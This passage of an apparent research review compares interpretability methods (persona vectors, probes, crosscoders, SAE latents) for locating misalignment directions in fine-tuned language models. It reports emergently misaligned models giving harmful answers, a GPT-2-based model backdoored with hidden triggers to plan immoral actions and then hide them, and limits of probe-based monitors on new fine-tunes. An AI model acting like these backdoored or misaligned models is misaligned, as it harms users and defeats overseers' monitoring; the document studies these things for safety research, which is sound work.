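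Adding the mean difference to an activation therefore raises every score that meets these assumptions. No other direction has this property. Suppose d = (1, 0), but a researcher steers along u = (0.8, 0.6). The model's weights could be β = (1, −2), which are compatible with the labels because β·d = 1. But β·u = 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so steering along u would lower the score that the researcher meant to raise.

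Steering with the mean difference doesn't require perfect labels. It still moves the model's concept in the intended direction if that concept is only correlated with what the researcher labelled. This is useful for a trait like "evil", where the judge's labels are unlikely to match the model's concept exactly.

The assumptions are still restrictive, because they require a concept with two values, a linear score, and exact averages rather than estimates from 100 responses. The steering guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not a minimum size. It also describes the best choice when β is unknown, and a direction fitted to the model's behaviour can do better. Wicaksana and colleagues trained steering vectors to make trait-showing answers more probable and scaled them to the same length as the mean-difference vectors. For "evil", the trained vectors raised the judge's score more per unit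 of steering strength in all six comparisons, across two models and three ways of steering several traits at once. With one of these methods on Llama, the slope was 0.426 for the trained vector and 0.097 for the mean-difference vector.

Erasure has a different limit. Its guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are not linear, so they may recover the trait from some other pattern. In a follow-up, EleutherAI describes a version of erasure that uses the true label of every example, and warns that it can make the concept easier for non-linear methods to extract. With equal numbers of both classes, this version moves both averages to their midpoint. If activations along v average 4 with the trait and 2 without it, both averages become 3. Ablation would set all these activations to 0, which also removes the 3 that the two classes have in common. So when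 ablation changes a model's behaviour, part of the effect may come from removing something that is present with or without the trait.

### The practical case

Extracting a persona vector takes only a few hundred short responses and a judge, far less than training an SAE requires. The vector also comes with a label, because the researcher specified the trait at the start, so nobody has to guess its meaning from the texts that activate it.

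Averaging differences takes little compute, so researchers can repeat the extraction on many models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for "evil" and three other traits at 17 points in the pre-training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B. Doing this with SAEs would have meant training a dictionary for each point or assuming one dictionary would fit them all. The team found usable vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training, and these early vectors still steered the finished assistant. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the corresponding vectors at the end of pre-training, so two directions can be rather different and still push a model towards the same trait.

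This is also evidence for part of the persona hypothesis, because the directions exist before assistant training begins. But in a second model, Apertus-8B, "evil" vectors extracted during most of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

An outsider with only the finished model cannot use model diffing but can still extract a persona vector. The original model alone is enough to extract a vector in advance and use it to monitor future fine-tunes.

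But this method works only if the model will produce both kinds of response. Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused to produce any positive examples when the instruction contained the word "evil". They instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and transferred it to the original, but that again requires a second model. Wu and Henriksson did obtain an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, so the failure may depend on the wording or other details of the set-up. Still, safety training probably makes misaligned characters, the ones that matter for emergent misalignment, harder to elicit than harmless ones.

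Testing a vector can also take more compute than extracting it. A full sweep over layers and strengths took Zeng and colleagues around 10 GPU-hours per trait.

### What else the average carries

The main objection is that evil answers also differ from good ones in other ways. They may be shorter, more sarcastic or more theatrical, and they use different words. The mean difference includes every such difference that is consistent across the responses. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their own direction may also encode response content or style. They therefore use it to trace which parts of the model contribute to that direction, not as a direct measure of emergent misalignment.

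Wicaksana and colleagues make the usual argument for pairing, which is that two responses to the same prompt share their topic, so subtracting one from the other cancels what they have in common and leaves the persona. This works for the topic but less well for tone. If a villain sneers in all 20 answers, the average difference still includes the sneer. Averaging over many questions removes differences that vary from question to question and keeps those that recur, whether or not they belong to the trait.

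Researchers can match the responses more closely. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, matched within each pair for length, topic and grammatical structure. Matching helps only with differences researchers have thought of, and it is easier with short sentences than with free-form answers. For example, a cruel answer and a kind answer to the question about the wallet would have to recommend different things.

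A subtler problem is that responses showing a trait such as "evil" can differ in content. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their "evil" responses into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare at every stage of training, partly because of the questions the researchers asked. An "evil" vector is therefore an average over the kinds of evil that the questions elicit. If bad financial advice strengthens a greedy character but the questions mostly elicit a sadistic one, the vector may understate the effect of fine-tuning.

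### Changing the source text

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested how much the type of source text matters. The OLMo-3 base model had no assistant training, so instead of giving it instructions, they had it continue texts about a character called Alex. Some texts described Alex and a hypothetical situation, some were dialogues, and some were stories. They extracted an "evil" vector from each type and from all three combined, then measured how much each vector raised the evil score, on a 0–100 scale, in new texts of each type.

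| Source of the vector | Increase in descriptions | Increase in dialogue | Increase in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Story | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three combined | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

The source clearly has some influence. In stories, the combined vector had more than twice the effect of the dialogue vector, whose effect was not statistically significant. A researcher who extracted the direction from dialogue and tested it in stories might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

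Yet the table supports the method more than the criticisms of it. If the vectors mainly carried the style of their source, each should have a larger effect than the others on its own type of text. But the dialogue vector had the smallest effect of the four in dialogue, and the story vector had only the third largest in stories. Every vector had its largest effect in dialogue, so the type of text used for testing mattered more than the type used for extraction. Scores varied between answers with standard deviations of 18 to 35 points, so the smaller gaps between vectors may be noise.

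Behavioural tests also support this method. Wu and Henriksson steered models that were writing short school answers and found fabricated evidence and internal contradictions as well as changes of tone. This is weak evidence that the vectors capture particular traits, because steering in either direction often lowered the quality of the answers, as a general disturbance would. The effects were more specific when the steered models graded answers instead, with models steered towards "evil" grading more harshly and those steered towards "good" grading more leniently.

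Haseeb and Tahir's test is closer to emergent misalignment. They used their direction to find attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) whose output pushes activations along it. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced the output of five such heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The misalignment rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, while replacing random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. In the medical model, the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with a fall to 33.5% when random heads were replaced. A direction that captured only style probably wouldn't have identified heads with such large effects, although the test used only nine questions.

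### Contrastive teacher forcing

Nadaf answers the objection more radically, by holding the words of the response fixed. In contrastive teacher forcing, a version of the instruction contrast, the model processes a given response instead of writing one. The method has three steps.

The model first answers a question under a neutral instruction that describes no speaker. Nadaf then runs that answer through the model twice, once after describing the speaker as a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after describing a careful and helpful writer. An automatic check confirms that the response tokens are identical in both runs. Nadaf averages each run's activations over the response tokens and subtracts the careful average from the reckless one. Since the words are the same, the difference has to come from what the model has been told about the speaker, not from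 the content or style of the response.

Nadaf kept four dimensions for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) instead of averaging all the differences into one direction. Twelve pairs of descriptions, measured at 24 layers, give 288 difference vectors per domain. A singular value decomposition finds the four perpendicular directions that account for as much of these vectors as possible. These directions span a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

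If the model represents a reckless speaker in the same way whatever the topic, the four subspaces should overlap. To measure this, Nadaf pairs up the directions of two subspaces as closely as possible and averages the squared cosines of the four angles between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across the six pairs of domains, it averaged 0.513 and ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. Two random four-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.00078. Code overlaps with the other domains almost as much as they overlap with each other, which matters because the first demonstration of emergent misalignment used insecure code.

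A large overlap between domains does not rule out the possibility that the persona subspace captures style. Nadaf repeated the extraction with contrasts in style, such as formal against casual, and found an even higher overlap between domains, 0.801. A high overlap is expected here, because formal language is much the same in medicine as in code. Comparing the persona subspace directly with the style subspace is a better test. Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for persona and another for style, and these overlapped by only 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. The persona subspace overlapped even less with a subspace for topic, at 0.097.

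An overlap of 0.182 is still more than 100 times the random level of about 0.0016, so the persona subspace has a stylistic component even though the response tokens never changed. The test also covers only the 12 style contrasts that Nadaf chose, and a different set might capture more.

Fixing the words introduces its own problems. The two descriptions contain different tokens, which can affect later activations. A neutral answer fits a careful writer better than a reckless one, so the difference may partly reflect a mismatch between the description and the text. The directions are also related to the direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565. And a model can represent a speaker as reckless without behaving recklessly itself, so Nadaf needed separate interventions to show that the subspace affects behaviour.

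A vector free of style may also not be the right one. Several of the latents that made GPT-4o misaligned were for sarcasm, and a villain's manner of speaking may be part of how the model represents a villain. Matching the contrasting responses fully in tone could therefore remove a real cause along with a confound, and lower the measured influence of the persona. Leaving the differences in tone risks attributing effects of sarcasm to the persona even when they are unrelated to harmful intent.

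## The case for supervised probes

A supervised probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations, such as those from misaligned and aligned answers, and its weights serve as a direction. Unlike a mean-difference direction, which depends only on the two averages, a probe's direction also depends on how individual activations vary around them. This makes probes good detectors, but it can shift their directions away from whatever causes the behaviour.

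### How a probe gets its weights

The usual probe is logistic regression, which converts an activation h into the probability that its label is 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The vector w has one weight for each entry of the activation h, and b is a constant. A score w·h + b of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels across all examples. Dividing w by its length gives a unit direction.

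Activations have thousands of entries, but researchers often have only a few hundred labelled answers. With 5,120 entries and 200 answers, many different weight vectors will almost certainly separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The labels alone therefore don't determine which direction the probe finds.

Regularisation narrows the choice by adding a penalty, λ times the squared length of w, to the quantity that training minimises. The effect is easiest to see in ridge regression, which applies the same penalty to a probe that predicts a number instead of a class. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, split the activations into perpendicular directions along which they are uncorrelated, and show that the probe's weight on each one is

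weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Suppose activations along one direction have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target. Along another they barely move, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the meaningless direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.1, they are about 0.24 and 0.01.

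As λ grows, the variance matters less and the weights approach being proportional to the covariances. For a binary label, those covariances are proportional to the mean difference. Logistic regression has the same limit. So a researcher who picks λ is partly deciding how closely the probe will resemble a mean-difference direction.

Feature scaling also changes the direction. Researchers often subtract each activation entry's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that the penalty treats large and small entries alike. To use the probe on unscaled activations, they must then divide each weight by that entry's standard deviation. Even under a very heavy penalty, the resulting direction is the mean difference with each entry divided by its variance.

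These settings vary between studies and are sometimes copied from earlier work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses λ = 10 on scaled activations, following earlier work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves a logistic-regression probe out of its main analysis because the probe's direction depends on these settings, and instead uses a truth direction with no settings to tune.

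### Testing a probe on new data

A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little because it might have fitted noise, so researchers test it on examples they held back. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. They often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on the choice of classification threshold.

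Testing a probe on held-out examples from the same source can show whether it has overfitted to noise, but not whether it relies on a misleading pattern that runs through the whole dataset. If the misaligned answers are all shorter, for example, a probe that detects length will pass. A harder test is to train the probe on one topic or model and apply it to another.

Probes with different weights can perform equally well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the activations have 8,192 entries but vary appreciably in fewer than 100 dimensions, so two probes can differ in all the other dimensions without changing their predictions. Ordinary cosine similarity between probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred between domains, while a version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%.

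### Why a probe differs from the mean difference

Suppose the activations in each class form a bell-shaped cloud around their average, μ₊ or μ₋, and both clouds have the same shape. The covariance matrix Σ describes that shape. The best linear classifier then points along

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression, given unlimited data, finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides δ by the noise variance along each principal axis of the noise. If the variance is the same in every direction, this scales every component equally and the probe points along δ. Otherwise, the two directions agree only if δ lies exactly along one of the principal axes.

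For example, suppose misaligned answers lie 2 units further than aligned ones along direction A and 1 unit further along direction B. The variance is 4 along A, because activations there also shift with the topic, and 0.25 along B. The probe's weights are then 2/4 = 0.5 on A and 1/0.25 = 4 on B. The probe weights B eight times as heavily as A, even though misalignment moves the activations twice as far along A. This is sensible for a detector, since a high value along A might only mean that the question was about medicine.

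But noise is not evidence of which direction the model uses. If later layers produce the bad behaviour from A, ablating the probe's direction would barely affect that behaviour, because it would only reduce the difference along A from 2 to about 1.85.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier, when they began interpreting classifier weights as maps of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's, even though it records none of the signal.

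They call such a weight vector a filter because it extracts a signal from the data. A pattern is the vector of how strongly the signal appears in each channel, here (1, 0). A filter has to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of the two it does.

In their two-class example, the averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ on average only in the first measurement. Because the noise in the two measurements is correlated, the best filter is proportional to (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the second measurement as on the first. Including the second measurement raises the correlation between the score and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92, which means misclassifying about 1% of examples instead of 7%.

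Haufe and colleagues also show that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the corresponding pattern, up to scale. In the two-class case, this cancels the Σ⁻¹ in the probe's formula and leaves the mean difference. A researcher who starts from a well-fitted probe to find where a trait appears in the activations may therefore end up with the direction that simple averaging would have given.

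The right vector depends on the purpose. Monitoring a model is like running a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, which needs an accurate filter. Ablation is more like surgery, where the surgeon needs the pattern to decide where to cut. But a pattern is only a correlation, and a feature can appear clearly in the activations without affecting the answer.

### Accuracy and causal effect in truth directions

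In 2023, Marks and Tegmark made the best-known comparison of the two kinds of direction, using true and false statements. They trained probes on simple claims, such as which country a city is in, and intervened while LLaMA-2 models judged whether Spanish words had been translated correctly. For false statements, they added the truth direction and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one it gives for true statements. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the model treated false statements as confidently true. They also did the reverse, subtracting the direction from true statements.

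In the 13-billion-parameter model, logistic regression directions trained on the city statements scored 0.13 and 0.19 in the two tests, while mean difference directions scored 0.77 and 0.90. The mean difference did better in seven of the eight conditions counted, although both kinds of probe classified the translation statements about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the city-trained directions scored 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the mean difference.

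Part of the difference may come from the size of the interventions. Each direction was scaled so that adding it would change its probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. For the mean difference, this gives a vector as long as the full distance between the two averages. For a probe pointing in another direction, it gives only the part of that distance along the probe's direction, so the logistic regression vector was always shorter.

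Later work suggests that regularisation matters too. Emneby and colleagues tested ridge probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took the activation for somebody born in, for example, the 1920s, replaced its component along the probe's direction with that of somebody born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. With an unregularised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best regularised probe, it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained on the outcomes of such swaps. The regularised probe was 26° from that direction, and the unregularised one was 85° from it.

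A probe's accuracy on held-out data does not guarantee that steering with its direction will have an effect. In the first experiment, the unregularised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out people, which was a warning sign. In a second experiment, on a small transformer trained on an artificial random process, an unregularised probe was about ten times as accurate as the regularised one on held-out data, yet steering with it had virtually no effect.

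These results only partly favour the mean difference. Interventions worked best at an intermediate penalty and got worse when the penalty was very large, where a two-class probe would approach the mean difference. Emneby and colleagues also needed intervention data to choose the penalty, so labels alone did not produce their successful probe. They studied regression on numerical targets, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to logistic-regression probes for a trait like "evil".

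### A personality probe that steers sometimes

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) fitted directions to graded scores on the Big Five personality traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score per trait and a description in its own words. They then put each description in the prompt, asked the model ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. They used ordinary linear regression, rather than logistic regression, to find one direction per trait and layer.

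The directions worked well as detectors, cleanly separating adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, particularly in the middle and later layers.

Steering had mixed results. When the model had to choose the five of ten statements that described it best, adding the extraversion direction moved its choices steadily from introverted to extraverted ones. This worked for directions fitted to the average activation over the prompt, but directions fitted to the prompt's last token did not steer reliably. When the prompt included a character description, the model answered according to that description at every steering strength. Open-ended answers showed little change on inspection, but they were not scored.

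The fitting procedure may be partly responsible. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting, and ten items on a five-point scale allow at most 41 different scores. Many directions in a large activation space fit 41 points perfectly, and the quality of the fit does not show which one affects behaviour. The weak result in open-ended text is a reason for caution in research on emergent misalignment, which usually measures misbehaviour with open-ended questions.

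### Probes for misaligned models

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained probes on a continuous-thought model, which reasons by feeding its own activations back in as inputs instead of writing its reasoning out. Nobody can read such reasoning, so a probe is one of the few ways to monitor it. Ramjee trained the model, a small one based on GPT-2, with two hidden triggers. An arming trigger was meant to make it reason immorally but still act morally, and it was meant to act immorally only when a release trigger was present too. The behaviour matched this design fairly well, with 91.7% of actions moral under the arming trigger alone and 87.6% immoral under both.

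Ramjee trained a regularised logistic-regression probe for each of six reasoning steps to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. Ramjee then tested the probes on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with neither trigger, which lead to nearly identical behaviour. Accuracy fell from 89.4% at the first step to 58.3% at the sixth, not far above chance. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it.

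The design prevents the probe from relying on the release trigger or the final action. The probe could still rely on the arming trigger, which is present in every positive example and absent from every negative one, in both training and testing. A probe that detected only a trace of that trigger would also do well, and the trace would plausibly fade over the six steps. Ramjee ran no intervention that could separate the two explanations.

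Probes trained directly on emergently misaligned models seem to be rare. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. They averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each answer and trained logistic-regression probes to predict whether a judge had scored the answer as harmful. In five-fold cross-validation, the probes' AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.95 and was highest in the middle layers. Probes trained on one fine-tuned model also beat chance when tested on another, in all 30 ordered pairs of models.

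This transfer fits the idea that different kinds of bad data strengthen a shared representation. But the probes read activations from the finished text, so they could instead be detecting words that harmful answers have in common. They could also be detecting the questions, because all six models answered the same 350 and some of these invite harmful answers more than others.

The choice of label strongly affected what the probes could predict. Weckauff and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict whether a model would describe itself as misaligned, and these reached an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. But they did not reliably predict harmful answers, and the harm probes did not reliably predict self-description. Three of the fine-tunes gave many harmful answers while consistently identifying with a description of an aligned AI.

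Weckauff and colleagues did not steer with their probes or ablate them, and causal tests of probes trained on emergently misaligned models appear to be very rare. However, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measures how well a misalignment feature separates misaligned from aligned responses at each layer and then steers with that feature. For most such probes, the published evidence covers only detection, so their causal share is unknown.

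### Detection without causation

Supervised probes are mainly useful for monitoring. A probe has an error rate that anyone can check on new labelled answers, which a readable description of an SAE latent lacks. A probe also produces a probability, so an operator can set a threshold based on how harmful missed cases and false alarms would be. When the two classes overlap, a probe that uses the covariance can separate them much better than the averages alone, as in the drop from 7% to 1% errors above.

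These advantages are smaller than they sound. With labelled examples, researchers can set a threshold and measure an error rate for a persona vector or a latent too. The error rate also holds only for data like the test set. For example, if a probe catches 90% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones, about 85% of its alarms will be false when one answer in a hundred is misaligned. The gain from using the covariance may not carry over to new data either, because the shape of the noise varies between datasets. Marks and Tegmark apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only to test data from the same source as the training data. Elsewhere they use the plain mean difference, which in the larger models was about as accurate as logistic regression.

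Probes can also be combined with the other methods. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains logistic regression on the activity of a few SAE latents associated with misalignment to predict a misaligned response before the model writes it. This makes the probe's inputs interpretable, but its weights are still a filter, so a latent might get a large weight only because it helps cancel noise.

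The main objection is that a probe may detect a correlate that the model never uses, as the inert birth-year probe clearly did. Defenders can reply that detection doesn't require causation, since a monitor can flag misaligned answers using anything that reliably accompanies them. This is a good reply as long as the correlation holds, but it is weakest for a new fine-tune or an unfamiliar kind of question, which is often where a developer most needs a warning.

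An inert probe direction also cannot be used to estimate causal share. Ablating it leaves the misalignment rate unchanged, so the estimated share is near zero even if a persona direction elsewhere in the activations causes all of the misbehaviour.

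## Whether the methods find the same directions

Published cosine similarities between directions from different methods range from 0.99 to −0.54. Few of these comparisons involve emergent misalignment, and none includes all three methods on the same misaligned fine-tune. A very small cosine may still be far above chance, and two vectors with a cosine of zero may have the same effect on a model.

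### Reading a cosine

If the cosine between two directions is c, each accounts for c² of the other's squared length. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to 98%, 0.80 to 64% and 0.17 to about 3%.

The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one gives a baseline. It averages zero and varies as much as a single entry of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation is about 0.017.

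A further difficulty is that the cosine between a probe's weights and a mean difference depends on how the axes of activation space are scaled, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains. A mean difference is a displacement between two points, while a probe's weights are a rule for scoring points, so rescaling an axis affects them differently. Suppose both are (1, 1), and a researcher doubles every value on the first axis. The displacement becomes (2, 1), but the weights have to become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, although nothing in the model has changed. Rotating the axes or rescaling them all equally does not change the cosine. The comparison therefore makes sense only if ordinary distance in activation space is the right measure. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation, a common step in training probes, changes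 that measure.

### Probes and mean differences

The closest agreement is between probes and mean differences fitted to the same responses. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, studied honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. For each trait, they collected contrasting responses to 50 training prompts and averaged the activations over each response. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe at every layer and measured its cosine with the mean difference. Averaged over layers, the cosine was 0.99 for compassion in Llama, 0.98 for compassion in Qwen and 0.94 for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen.

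Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to overlap between the classes. Qwen's honest and dishonest responses are harder to separate, so the probe's direction moves away from the mean difference to classify more of them correctly. This is consistent with the covariance formula for a regularised probe. When the classes are far apart, the mean difference already classifies nearly every example correctly, so using the covariance improves accuracy little.

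Some of the agreement may come from the small training set. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a family of discriminants that runs from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference as the penalty grows. With fewer examples than dimensions, the unpenalised end of the family is the mean difference minus the part that lies along directions in which examples of the same class vary. The 50 honesty scenarios give 100 averaged activations, and their deviations from the two class averages span at most 98 of Llama's 8,192 dimensions. If the mean difference had no special relation to those 98 dimensions, they would hold about 1.2% of its squared length, and removing all of that part would still leave a cosine of 0.994 with the original mean difference. This estimate is rough because real activations vary mostly along a few directions, the mean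 difference probably lies partly along them, and a logistic-regression probe is not quite the same discriminant. But a probe trained on thousands of examples could differ much more from the mean difference.

Even a modest change in a direction's angle can affect how well it steers. Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along their family of directions in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment, with the same limit on how much each direction could disturb the model's predictions on neutral text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for detection. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, though this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched. In *Probing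 and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the mean difference steers better than a logistic regression probe for deception and awareness of high stakes, but worse for sycophancy.

Emergent misalignment probably resembles honesty in Qwen more than compassion in Llama, because Weckauff and colleagues' probes did not separate harmful answers cleanly from the rest, so the classes overlapped a good deal. If class overlap explains the cosine of 0.80, the probe and mean-difference directions for harmful answers should agree less than the three higher cosines suggest.

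Herbster and colleagues also tested their honesty direction on a misaligned fine-tune of Llama-3.3-70B. Training on risky financial advice had lowered the model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tune with the original model's direction raised the score to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the steering method. They conclude that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction, which is more than the result supports. If the direction had turned by 40°, its cosine with the original would still be 0.77, and steering along the original would presumably still work. Extracting the direction again from the fine-tune and measuring its cosine with the original would test for rotation directly.

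### A learned feature and a persona vector

Learned features agree much less closely with persona vectors. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made the comparison with a crosscoder, the two-model version of a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations of the original model and the fine-tune on the same token, encodes both into a single list of latent activities z, and reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder:

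ĥ(original) = W(original) z

ĥ(fine-tuned) = W(fine-tuned) z

Each latent therefore has two decoder vectors, one per model. The latent contributes equally to both models if the vectors are equally long, and belongs mainly to one model if that model's vector is much longer.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because those effects are small and add little to the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations, and reserve 80% of the latents for reducing that penalty. After training, they take the three latents with the most extreme ratio of decoder lengths and test them by steering. When they ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, no latent stood out, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

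In Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the main misalignment latent was number 14016 in a dictionary of 17,920. It is most active on sexual role-play, manipulation and speculative investment, and steering along it makes the original model misaligned. Kassem and colleagues compared the latent with persona vectors they made using Chen and colleagues' procedure. Its cosine similarity was 0.171 with a vector for a "toxic" persona and 0.175 with one for a "refusal" persona, the highest of any latent in the dictionary. In describing their method, they mention only an "evil" vector, which is presumably the one they later call toxic.

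A cosine of 0.171 is about ten standard deviations above zero, given a standard deviation of 0.017. Some of that comes from taking the best match in a large dictionary, but if all 17,920 decoder vectors were random, the best match would typically reach only about 0.067. The match is therefore well above chance by this standard, but it is slight, since the two directions are 80° apart and the latent accounts for only about 3% of the persona vector's squared length.

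Random vectors are an easy standard to beat, though, because decoder vectors and persona vectors both describe real activations. Those activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, so any two of these vectors are likely to overlap more than random vectors would. The largest of 17,920 draws from a normal distribution is usually about four standard deviations above the mean. If the cosines in this dictionary had a standard deviation of 0.043 instead of 0.017, chance alone would produce a best match of about 0.17. Kassem and colleagues do not report the cosines of the other latents, which would show whether the cosine for latent 14016 is unusually high.

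Two separate rankings picked out the same latent, which is better evidence that the methods find the same directions. Kassem and colleagues selected latent 14016 by its decoder lengths and steering effect, without using the persona vectors, and it was also the latent closest to them. If the two criteria were unrelated, the chance of that would be 1 in 17,920 for either vector. But a latent for toxic behaviour should not be equally close to a vector for refusal. Perhaps the match reflects something both vectors share, such as harmful content in the conversation.

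Kassem and colleagues note that some latents in earlier work had cosines near 0.4 with persona vectors. They suggest that the difference arises because their latent combines several misaligned behaviours, whereas the earlier ones each represented a narrower persona. When they enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, the effect did split among roughly six latents, each of which could steer behaviour. But an "evil" persona vector is itself an average over several kinds of evil, so a broad latent might just as well match it better than a narrow one. Kassem and colleagues do not give the cosines of the six smaller latents, which would help to show whether narrower latents match better.

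### Agreement built in by selection

A cosine between a latent and a mean difference is weak evidence that the two methods agree if researchers used that cosine to choose the latent. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen ranked latents by their cosine with the before-and-after mean difference δ, so every latent on their shortlist agrees with δ by construction.

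Such a shortlist could arise by chance. If the 131,072 decoder vectors in the Qwen SAE were random, the top 200 would all have cosines above about 0.05, and the highest would be about 0.07. The weakest match among Arditi and Chen's final latents has a cosine of 0.077, barely above the best random match.

Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both ranked latents by how much their activity changed, so comparing those latents with a persona vector would be a fairer test. Delta-Crosscoder is an intermediate case. Its extra penalty trains the decoder vectors to reproduce differences between the two models, so a high cosine with an average before-and-after difference would be unsurprising. The persona vectors come from contrasting instructions instead, which makes the cosine of 0.17 more informative.

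### One latent or several

A single latent may be the wrong thing to compare with a persona vector. If k perpendicular latents have cosines c₁, …, cₖ with the vector, together they account for

c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²

of its squared length. Six perpendicular latents with cosines of 0.17 would account for 17%, which is equivalent to a single cosine of 0.42. About 35 of them would account for the whole vector. Decoder vectors in a real dictionary are not perpendicular, so researchers have to project the persona vector onto the latents' span (the set of all their weighted sums) rather than add up squares.

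Adding latents to a set never reduces the share of a vector's squared length that the set accounts for. On average, k random directions capture k/3,584 of the squared length, and any 3,584 linearly independent directions capture all of it, whatever they represent. The share for ten misalignment latents is therefore informative only when compared with the share for ten other latents selected in a similar way.

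Some evidence suggests that misalignment involves several latents. OpenAI found some that drive misalignment and others that protect against it but are weakened by fine-tuning. A before-and-after difference would contain the first kind with a positive sign and the second with a negative sign, so no single latent could match it closely. Drake and Eberstadt describe the misalignment persona in Qwen2.5 as a partially shared subspace rather than one universal axis. This fits Nadaf's finding that persona subspaces from different domains have an overlap of about 0.5.

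### Whether any direction is privileged

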